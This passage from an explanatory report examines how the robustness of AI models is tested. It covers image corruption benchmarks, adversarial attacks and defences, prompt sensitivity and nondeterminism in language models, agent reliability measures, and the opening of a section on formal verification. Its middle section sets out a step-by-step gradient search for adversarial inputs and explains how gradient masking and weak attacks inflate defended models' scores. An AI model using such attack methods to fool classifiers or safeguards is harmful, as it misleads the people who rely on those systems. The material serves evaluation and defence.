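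*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the measure to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, using 49 types of corruption. Qwen3-VL-30B had the best (lowest) score on MMBench, a general set of questions, at 62.9 per cent. InternVL3.5-14B had the best score on MMMU-Pro, a harder set, at 85.0 per cent. These scores are relative to a reference model, so a buyer also needs the absolute error rates. If the reference gets 60 per cent of blurred images wrong, a model with a corruption error of 63 per cent for blur still gets 38 per cent wrong.

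An average over many corruptions can also hide a weakness to the one that matters. *From Code to Field* (2025) tested networks that diagnose mango leaf diseases from photographs, applying 19 types of corruption at several severities. Xception had a lower mean corruption error than two larger general-purpose networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, but its error rose more than 1.3 times as much as ResNet-101's for several types of noise. LCNN had the lowest mean error but was weaker on frost and fog. A grower with a cheap, noisy camera should therefore not choose Xception based on its average error.

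As of August 2025, the best entry on RobustBench's public leaderboard for corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs labels 96.56 per cent of the clean images and 92.78 per cent of the corrupted ones correctly. This drop of less than 4 points suggests that ordinary damage to images is nearly a solved problem, at least for small pictures.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, caution that a high score on ImageNet-C may only mean that a model was trained on similar corruptions. In 2019, those corruptions were new to a model trained on clean photographs, but developers now train on billions of images from the web, many of them already blurred, noisy or compressed. They therefore designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models on more than 130,000 distorted images. Accuracy was much lower than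 on ImageNet-C and differed far more between models. The best models still matched or beat the best of 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds.

Mosaics and stickers don't resemble the faults of an X-ray machine, so a hospital has little use for these scores. It can still ask the supplier which alterations the developers used in training. If they trained the model on scans with artificial noise, a test with the same noise shows how well the model handles noise it was trained on, but the new scanner's noise may be different.

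Many developers now build classifiers on a vision foundation model, a large network that turns any image into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six such models from OpenAI and Meta on images altered by nine kinds of everyday editing, such as JPEG compression and changes of brightness. They found that the models were generally not robust, and that the edits also lowered the accuracy of classifiers that used the embeddings. This seems to conflict with the high scores on ImageNet-C. One possible explanation is that a classifier can still assign a broad label such as "dog" after a shift in the embedding that would make it get a finer distinction wrong. A hospital whose archive compresses images before the model reads them should include that compression in its tests.

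### Searching for the worst case

All the tests so far apply changes without regard to the model's weak points, so they suit accidental changes but not deliberate attacks. In the first X-ray example, the worst choice of pixel changes moved the gap between the scores about a thousand times as far as random changes of the same size. The tester therefore has to search for the worst case too.

The most common searches use the gradient. Write "loss" for a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient is a list with one entry per pixel, each showing how fast the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. Someone with access to the model's weights can compute the whole list in about the time the model needs to label a few images. With a limit of 0.03 per pixel, the search goes like this:

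1. Start with an image that the model labels correctly, usually after adding a little random noise within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient.
3. Change every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss, making it brighter if its entry is positive and darker if it is negative.
4. Move any pixel that is now more than 0.03 from its original value back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
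5. Ask the model for a label. If the label is wrong, the search has found an adversarial input. If not, return to step 2, because the gradient is different at the new image.
6. After a fixed number of rounds without success, start again with different noise.

A pixel that begins at 0.50 and always has a positive entry moves to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and then stays there. This repeated search is called projected gradient descent. A faster version, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of 0.03. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering adversarial inputs and Goodfellow and colleagues with the single-step method.

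A successful search demonstrates an actual failure, but when a search finds none, a better one might still succeed. The share of images that withstand an attack, called robust accuracy, is therefore an upper limit on the model's real robustness, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. An attack can be weak because it takes a single step, which can overshoot, or because it runs too few rounds and stops too early.

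Some defences also make the gradient useless to an attack without making the model more stable, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of ten levels before the image reaches the model. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and step 3 has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change that crosses a rounding threshold can still flip the label. Gradient masking is easy to mistake for robustness, especially when the people who designed the defence also choose the attack.

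### What a standard attack changed

In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack that needs no tuning. Two are gradient searches that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. It uses no gradient, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. An image counts as robust only if the model still labels it correctly after all four attacks. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein used the package to re-test more than 50 defended models and found published robustness figures that were more than 10 percentage points too high.

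RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every model it lists, so the figures are comparable. On its CIFAR-10 list of April 2026, four published defences, two of them from leading conferences, label at most 1.35 per cent of attacked images correctly, though all do well on clean ones. Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, for example, labels 93.79 per cent of clean images correctly and 0.26 per cent of attacked ones.

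Designers can, even unintentionally, build a defence that stops the four searches in the standard attack but no others. RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has measured with an attack adapted to the particular model. For a defence called MeanSparse, accuracy falls from 75.28 to 73.10 per cent, which moves the defence from first place to second. For one based on stable neural ODEs, it falls from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent. A buyer should ask whether anyone outside the supplier's company has tried to break the specific defence.

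### What the gap means for a user

The table shows leading results against attacks that may change every pixel by a small amount. The CIFAR figures come from RobustBench's lists of April 2026. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the average of 30 defended models. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

| Images and model | Limit per pixel | Correct on clean images | Correct under attack |
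|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best defended model | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended model | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, best defended model | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, average defended model | 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

A limit of 8/255 is 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1. Out of 100 images, the best CIFAR-10 model labels about 6 wrongly without any attack and 20 correctly unless an attacker alters them successfully. The other 74 have withstood every attack tried so far. In 2018 the figure comparable to this 74 was 44, so defences have improved a great deal. The gap of 20 points measures failures against an opponent who can alter the image and search for the best alteration, not failures in ordinary use.

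The table suggests that the defence lowers accuracy on clean images by only about 1 point. This understates the loss, because the defended network is much larger and its developers trained it on 300 million additional synthetic images. Bunzel compared 186 defended models with undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, the defended models tested at 8/255 were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than undefended networks of the same or a similar design, and 12 points less accurate than the best undefended model, which reaches 99.5 per cent. On ImageNet, the differences were 8.5 and 17.9 points. For about half of the 186 models, Bunzel had to use an undefended network of a similar design, but all the ImageNet comparisons use the same design.

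A user accepts this loss of accuracy on every image but benefits only when someone attacks. Suppose the best undefended CIFAR-10 model gets every attacked image wrong. Compared with that model, the best defended one makes 5.8 more mistakes per 100 unattacked images and about 74 fewer per 100 attacked images. It therefore makes fewer mistakes overall once more than about 7 images in 100 are attacked. A filter for spam images may well receive that many, while a hospital that controls its own scanners and network probably won't. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but an attacker would pick the images where a mistake does the most damage. A later section covers how developers train defended models and how they can prove stability instead of testing it.

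### How many tests are enough

Suppose a model passes all 3,000 tests. If its true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of passing them all would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and a higher failure rate would make that chance smaller. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. For n tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

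Strict requirements therefore take many scans to check. Under the earlier calculation, the hospital can have at most 1 changed label per 1,200 urgent scans. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this limit, it would need to test about 3,600 urgent scans and find no changed labels, but it sees only 1,200 a year. If one label changes, it would need about 5,700 scans. The hospital could pool its scans with those of other hospitals if their patients and equipment are similar enough.

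The rule holds only for independent tests, and altered copies of one scan are not independent. Ten copies each of 300 scans make 3,000 comparisons. But if instability depends on the particular scan, as in the case where all the flips fell on 30 patients, the copies add almost no information. The hospital then has in effect 300 independent tests, and its limit is 1 per cent instead of 0.1. Dependence also makes a measured rate less precise. With 1,000 scans and ten copies each, the 3 per cent flip rate has a margin of about 0.3 points either way if the flips are independent, but about 1.1 points if they are concentrated in a few scans.

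The result also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. About 15 per cent of the hospital's images come from portable scanners, so a random draw of 3,000 images contains about 450 of these. A clean run therefore puts an upper limit of about 0.7 per cent on the failure rate for portable images, nearly seven times the overall limit. If the supplier's test set contained no portable images, the run would provide no evidence about them.

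Testers shouldn't mix tests that estimate a failure rate with tests that hunt for failures. Dong and colleagues call these assessment testing and debug testing. In debug testing, engineers concentrate on the inputs most likely to fail, which is the quickest way to find faults to repair. If 40 out of 200 such inputs fail, that doesn't mean the model will fail 20 per cent of the time in use. To estimate that rate, testers have to draw inputs according to the operational profile or weight the results to match it.

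### The methods in the draft standard

In June 2026, after the ballot, ISO still listed Part 3 as a draft. It covers five groups of methods.

| Method | What the tester measures | How the tester uses the result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The loss of accuracy, or of another measure, between normal and altered data | Pass if the loss is below a threshold |
| Targeted test | The share of tests failed for one kind of change, as in metamorphic testing | Pass if the share is below a threshold |
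| Reliability engineering | The probability that a random change within the limit breaks the requirement | Pass if the probability is below a critical level |
| Separability | An estimate of the smallest change that alters the answer | Comparison between models only |
| Curvature | How strongly the surface formed by the model's outputs bends | Comparison between models only |

ISO lets the organisation that runs the test choose the thresholds, but requires it to set them beforehand and justify them in writing. This prevents a supplier from measuring a loss of 4 points and then declaring 5 acceptable.

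Methods from reliability engineering help when failures are very rare. A tester who draws changes at random needs millions of trials to observe a failure with a probability of one in a million. Multi-level splitting needs far fewer because it works in stages. The tester draws 1,000 random changes to a scan and keeps the 100 that bring the two scores closest together. From these, the tester generates 1,000 new variants that are at least as close, keeps the closest tenth, and continues until some labels flip. If that takes six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, the estimate is one in a million after about 6,000 trials. The estimate can miss a kind of failure that no early sample came near.

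Separability methods estimate how steeply the scores can change near an image. The tester samples slopes at many nearby points, then estimates the steepest slope in the neighbourhood using extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the highest flood in a century. This estimate replaces the Lipschitz constant L in the earlier calculation of a safe distance. If the estimate is too low, the calculated distance is too large, which is a good reason for ISO to limit the method to comparisons.

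ISO is less careful about entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its confidence over the possible answers. According to the draft, low entropy across all predictions suggests greater robustness, but a model can be very confident and still wrong, as in the earlier example of the child's X-ray. A hospital shouldn't accept low entropy as evidence without one of the direct tests.

The ISO draft also requires regular tests on recent data during operation, against the same thresholds as during development, and expects them more often where the risk is high. It recommends another test when a supplier adapts the model to new hardware, because adapted models often store their weights with fewer digits. The hospital can run the same 1,000 scans through the original and adapted models and count how many labels differ.

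## Measuring consistency in language models and agents

The X-ray model returns one of two labels, so a program can tell immediately whether its answer has changed, but a language model returns text. It continues a given text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around the network then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next step.

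Suppose the hospital uses a language model to identify which of its radiologists' written reports describe a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. (The example and its numbers are invented.) Text has no natural measure of distance, so the tester can't set a limit on changes like the 0.003 per pixel used for images. The answers are also hard to compare. "Yes, on the left" and "There is a left-sided pneumothorax" mean the same thing but share almost no words, and a good answer to "What should we do next?" can take hundreds of forms. The model's answer may also vary when the same prompt is repeated unchanged.

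### The same prompt twice

Some of this variation is deliberate. The software usually picks the next token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced the cause to the way computers add numbers.

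A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. With three digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model does a huge number of additions for every token. If the two most probable tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can swap their order, and everything after that token may differ.

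The order of the additions changes because a server processes prompts that arrive at about the same time together, in a batch, and to save time its programs split up the sums differently for small and large batches. The hospital's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, although no information passes between their requests and the hospital's. Thinking Machines Lab rejects a common explanation, that the order changes because graphics processors have many cores working in parallel, which finish in an unpredictable order. Its engineers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a processor and got identical results each time. They also point out that the operations a language model normally uses to produce text don't depend on which core finishes first.

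To measure the effect, the engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the engineers replaced the programs with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

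Queens is part of New York City, so the texts differed only in wording at the first split. Counting different texts can greatly exaggerate how often the answers differ.

Adding numbers in a fixed order slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved fixed-order version, about 62 per cent longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for a later implementation in other server software. Such a slowdown may be acceptable to a hospital that runs its own model and has to reconstruct later why the model gave a certain answer. Customers of a commercial service usually cannot choose the order in which the provider's servers add numbers.

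Identical outputs from repeated runs also help a tester, because any difference between the answers to two wordings must then come from the wording. But they don't make the model more stable. If "yes" and "no" are almost tied for some report, a server that computes in a fixed order returns the same answer every time, even though an extra comma in the report might reverse it. Repeated runs on such a server can't detect near ties, so the tester also has to alter the prompt.

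### Altering the prompt

The tests below are metamorphic tests, so they don't require knowing the correct answers. In the example, the model chooses between "yes", "no" and "unclear", labelled A, B and C.

| Test | Alteration |
|---|---|
| Repeated run | None |
| Rewording | "Does the report describe a collapsed lung?" becomes "According to the report, has a lung collapsed?" |
| Typing errors | "Does teh report describe a colapsed lung?" |
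| Format | The options have the labels 1, 2 and 3, or extra blank lines between them |
| Reordering | "No" comes before "yes" |
| Translation | Report and question are in Spanish |

Each of these tests can mislead. Rewording a question may change its correct answer. For example, a report that says "no pneumothorax" does mention one, so "Does the report mention a pneumothorax?" may have a different answer from the original question. After reordering the options, the tester has to compare the chosen options rather than their letters, because a model that always picks A gives the same letter both times but the opposite answer. A translation test mixes instability with translation mistakes and a weaker command of the second language, and is worth doing only if the operating domain includes that language.

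Before using the altered questions in *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked whether they kept all the information needed to answer them. A language model reviewed 100 examples of each type of alteration on each benchmark, and three experts reviewed 35 examples of each type most likely to damage the meaning, such as merged words. The information was intact in 99.8 per cent of the cases judged. A hospital can use the same procedure on its own reports, with radiologists as the experts.

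Tests of consistency should start by repeating identical prompts, which gives a baseline for the other results. If the answer differs in 4 per cent of pairs of identical prompts and in 7 per cent of pairs of reworded prompts, the wording accounts for about 3 of the 7 percentage points. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so their figures include run-to-run variation. They describe their measure as an upper bound on the effect of the alterations.

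### Deciding whether two answers agree

The simplest way to decide whether two answers are the same is exact match, in which a program compares their characters, perhaps ignoring capitalization and punctuation. This works well for a letter or a number, but it overstates inconsistency between sentences because it counts "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung" as a disagreement.

A tester can compare the meanings of two answers by treating them as equal if each entails the other. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. A separate model usually judges entailment, and it makes mistakes. The rule also rejects pairs in which one answer is more detailed than the other. "The left lung has collapsed" entails "a lung has collapsed" but not the reverse, so the pair fails even if the side doesn't matter for the purpose. A rule that requires entailment in only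 one direction accepts this pair, but it also accepts pairs in which the missing detail is important.

In the third method, a language model judges whether the two answers agree. It can handle synonyms and long answers, but when real conflicts are rare, its false reports can outnumber them. Suppose the hospital's model gives conflicting answers in 2 per cent of pairs, and the judge misses a tenth of these conflicts and wrongly reports a conflict in 3 per cent of the other pairs. The judge then reports conflicts in 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 4.7 per cent, of all pairs. This is more than twice the real rate, and more than 60 per cent of the reported conflicts are false. People should therefore read a sample of the pairs, including some in which the judge found no conflict, so that the tester can correct the figure.

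Judges are themselves language models, so the wording of their instructions can affect their scores. *JudgeSense* (2026) is a benchmark for this weakness. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check, using two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to score seven models' answers to school science questions. The average scores were almost identical, but one model's apparent instability depended heavily on the judge. When the wording of the prompt changed, the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash had a standard deviation of 0.5 points with the GPT judge, but 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers. These judges also had an easier task than a hospital's would, because they were given the correct answer along with the model's.

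### How much of prompt sensitivity is real

In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues drew attention to what they called spurious features in prompts. According to Romanou and colleagues' summary, small changes of format, such as different capitals, spaces or separators, could significantly affect a model's performance. Others found that the order of the options in multiple-choice questions had a similar effect. Hua and colleagues cite a case in which replacing the letters of the options with numbers completely reversed the ranking of four models. It became normal to assume that a language model's score depended heavily on the arbitrary choice of prompt.

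Hua and colleagues suspected that scoring methods caused some of the measured inconsistency. Many earlier studies compared the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options, or searched its text for a fixed pattern such as "Answer: B". A pattern search marks "The correct option is the second one" as wrong even when the second option is correct, and changing the template (the fixed wording around the question) can change how often this happens. The team tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. On school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates under the old scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

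On the mathematics benchmark, the usual scoring program already recognises equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. This supports the researchers' explanation, because the instability was small wherever the scoring could recognise a correct answer in another form, with or without a judge.

The choice of prompt template still affects whether some answers are correct. For each benchmark, people judged one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 73 per cent of the questions, all 12 answers got the same verdict, right or wrong. For the rest, the verdict depended on the template, and this share rose from 27 per cent overall to 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues take the high agreement as further evidence that templates hardly matter. That is reasonable when comparing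 average scores, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. It is less reassuring for a patient who relies on the model's answer about a single report, since that answer may be right under one template and wrong under another.

The figure needs the same care as the affected share in image tests, because it grows with the number of templates. If deviating verdicts were scattered evenly over all the answers, a rate of about 2.6 per cent would affect 27 per cent of questions. Some of the deviations may also be run-to-run variation, which the study does not separate out. The figure can also miss inconsistency, because a model that gives two different wrong answers gets the verdict "wrong" both times and counts as consistent.

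Clean rewording is also just one kind of alteration. Romanou and colleagues tested newer models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and grouped the alterations by type. The table shows how many points of accuracy a model lost under the worst alteration in each group, averaged over the six sets.

| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Stray characters around the prompt | Added phrases | Clean rewording |
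|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Apart from GPT-5, these models lose almost nothing when the wording changes but the text stays clean, which fits the results of Hua and colleagues. Every model still loses several points when the text contains typing and spacing errors. Romanou and colleagues caution that GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and a language model may make a question easier by tidying it up, which real users don't do. Letting the model reason in writing before it answered did little to reduce the losses from typing and spacing errors. Claude Opus 4.5 became more accurate, but its average loss from these errors fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. A hospital whose staff type in a hurry should therefore take its test prompts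 from its own records without correcting the mistakes.

### Repeated success

An agent is a language model that uses tools to act over several steps. It might look up a booking, read the fare rules and then issue a refund, with the result of each step added to the prompt for the next. One different token early on can lead to a different search and eventually a different refund. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary airline agent that approves the same request on three of five attempts and refuses it on the other two. The airline would then be treating customers in identical circumstances differently, and may be legally liable for it.

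An agent's average success rate, the usual measure, doesn't show how consistent the agent is. For example, two hypothetical agents each attempt five tasks five times. Agent A succeeds on four of the five attempts at every task. Agent B always succeeds at four tasks and always fails at the fifth. Both have a success rate of 80 per cent.

Rabanser and colleagues tell them apart with a measure of outcome consistency. For T tasks, where p is the share of successful runs for one task, it is

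C = (1/T) × the sum of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

The formula comes from the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. This variance is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5. Dividing it by 0.25 gives a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting that from 1 gives the consistency, 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)². For agent A, every p is 0.8, so C = 0.6² = 0.36. For agent B, every p is 0 or 1, and both values give a consistency of 1, so C = 1.

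Agent B is easier to make safe. One round of testing reveals the task it can't do, and the company can then block that task or pass it to a person. Its developers can also reproduce the failure while they look for the cause. Agent A may fail at any task, including one it passed in the test, so the company would have to check every result or accept that one in five is wrong. However, a high consistency score alone doesn't show that an agent performs well, since an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1.

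With only five runs per task, the measure overstates the consistency of an inconsistent agent. If agent A's true chance of success is 80 per cent, it will by luck succeed in all five runs of some tasks, and those tasks will count as perfectly consistent. Its measured score would be about 0.49 on average, while its true score is 0.36. More runs bring the measured score closer to the true one.

The difference also shows in how often several attempts all succeed. If agent A's attempts are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Researchers often write the chance that all k attempts succeed as pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds as pass@k. The two agents' averages over the five tasks are as follows.

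| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 99.97% | 80% |
| Five successes in five (pass^5) | 33% | 80% |

Agent A looks nearly perfect by pass@5 and poor by pass^5. Pass@5 suits tasks where a reliable check can pick out a good attempt, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. An agent handling refunds gets no second attempt, so pass^5 is the better guide there. To have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row, an agent needs a success rate of about 99 per cent per attempt.

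*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) also recommends reporting how often all k attempts succeed, because average accuracy does not measure the probability of performing correctly every time. It adds that a system has behaved reliably if it detects gaps in its reasoning and passes the case to a person. If a test counted every referral as a failure, agent B would lose marks for handing over the one task it can't do. But an agent that handed over everything would get full marks if every referral counted as a success, so a tester should report coverage (the share of tasks the agent handles itself) next to the success rate.

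The same arithmetic works for altered prompts. Romanou and colleagues split the total variance of right and wrong answers into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. If the five attempts in the example were five versions of a prompt, differences between versions would account for all of agent A's variance and none of agent B's. In the study, they accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

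### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues derived four dimensions, with twelve measures in total, from what aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries require of their equipment. They use "robustness" in the narrow sense.

| Dimension | Measure | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across runs |
| | Choice of actions | How often each type of action occurs in each run |
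| | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in each run |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool interfaces, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | The gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
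| | Discrimination | The share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | The squared difference between confidence and result, averaged and subtracted from 1 |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations were when it did break one |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent succeeds at seven of ten tasks and reports 70 per cent confidence after each. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which three results are wrong. Suppose another agent reports 90, 80 and 60 per cent after three successes, and 70 and 30 per cent after two failures. The success has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the agent's discrimination is 5/6, or 0.83. A company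 that wants to check only the doubtful results needs an agent with good discrimination. An agent's Brier score improves with both better calibration and better discrimination.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the score because an average would hide rare but catastrophic behaviour. They treat safety as a separate condition that an agent has to meet.

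The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service employee, talking to a simulated customer and changing a database. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contain errors such as wrong answer keys.

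Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. It also received five rewordings of every task, which GPT-4o wrote to look hastily typed, with abbreviations, fragments and small mistakes. A further test injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20 per cent of the calls to tools and services. Another changed the format of the data the tools returned, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the agent's actions for broken rules.

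### What the study found

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

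Agents chose similar actions from run to run but took them in a different order. If a coding agent searches, edits and tests in one run, and edits, searches and tests in the next, its choice of actions is identical. The measure of order counts the replacements, insertions and deletions needed to turn one list into the other, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. This example needs two changes to a list of three, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Such variation matters when someone has to audit the agent's work but hardly matters when only the result is important, so Rabanser and colleagues let users drop these measures where variety is welcome, as in brainstorming.

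Most agents handled faults and changed interfaces well, with scores close to the maximum. The result for faults is weaker evidence than the 20 per cent fault rate suggests, because in the team's published pseudocode the fault program itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of recovery. All three retries fail about 10 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiment followed the pseudocode, only about 2 per cent of calls ended in an error that the agent had to deal with. An agent that makes 20 calls would then meet at least one such error in about a third of its runs. The team also notes that it tested only some of the changes to the environment that occur in practice.

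The models differed much more in how they handled rewordings. The newest ones were modestly better, and most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a great deal on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline agent has few possible actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, while an agent on the open web may start a different search and build on the mistake. Because the rewordings contained typing errors and fragments as well as new phrases, the study can't show which of these lowered accuracy. Results from Romanou and colleagues point to the typing errors, though they come from multiple-choice questions rather than agents.

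Like accuracy in the image tests, the ratio used for robustness also misses changes that cancel out.

Calibration, or how accurately an agent estimates how often it is right, improved clearly in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's. Discrimination, or how well an agent can tell when it is right, improved on τ-bench, where the simulated customer's reactions may give the agent a clue. It did not improve on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund.

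Rabanser and colleagues list several limits. They covered two benchmarks and used only one scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) for each, and another scaffold could give different results. A language model judged safety, and the choice of measures is partly subjective. Temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the highest accuracy. Each of the 26 τ-bench tasks used accounts for almost 4 points of accuracy, so small differences between models on that benchmark mean little.

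A company can't assume these scores apply to its own agent. Pan and colleagues want evidence for the exact configuration in use, and they want the affected parts retested whenever the prompt, the model, a tool or the workflow changes.

### Whether better models will make these measures unnecessary

Until agents are perfectly accurate, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition and is well calibrated if it always reports full confidence. They reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

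The objection has some force for outcome consistency even when accuracy is less than perfect. If the average success rate is a, consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)², the value it takes when every task has the same chance of success. Agent A's score of 0.36 is therefore the lowest possible for an agent with 80 per cent accuracy. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95 per cent accuracy and 0.96 at 99 per cent. As accuracy on a fixed set of tasks approaches 100 per cent, the range of possible scores narrows, so this measure adds less information.

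High average accuracy does not guarantee good results on the other measures. An agent that is accurate on neatly written tasks may be much less accurate on hastily typed ones, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time may be just as confident when it is wrong. If it handles 1,000 refunds a day, it gets ten wrong, and the average does not show whether those are small errors that staff can find or large ones that nobody notices.

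## Proving that no small change alters the answer

A certificate proves that no change within the stated limit alters the answer, whereas a search for such a change can miss one that exists. However, Meng and colleagues note that a proof requires detailed knowledge of the system and usually takes more resources than testing. Most methods need the network's weights, so a supplier that keeps them secret has to produce the certificates itself.

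A program that looks for such proofs is called a verifier. It is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. A verifier that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that verifying a neural network is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete.

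### Bounding a small network by hand

An invented network has two inputs, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5. It computes two intermediate values, called hidden units, and then an output:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- y = h2 − 2·h1

The function max(0, ·), known as a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The answer is "urgent" if y is positive and "routine" if it is negative. Here h1 = 0.5, h2 = 1.5 and y = 0.5, so the answer is "urgent". Does the answer stay "urgent" if each input can move by up to 0.1?

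Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lowest and a highest value:

1. x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. x1 − x2 lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. Both are positive, so h1 has the same range.
3. x1 + x2 lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and so does h2.
4. y lies between 1.3 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.1 and 1.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.1.

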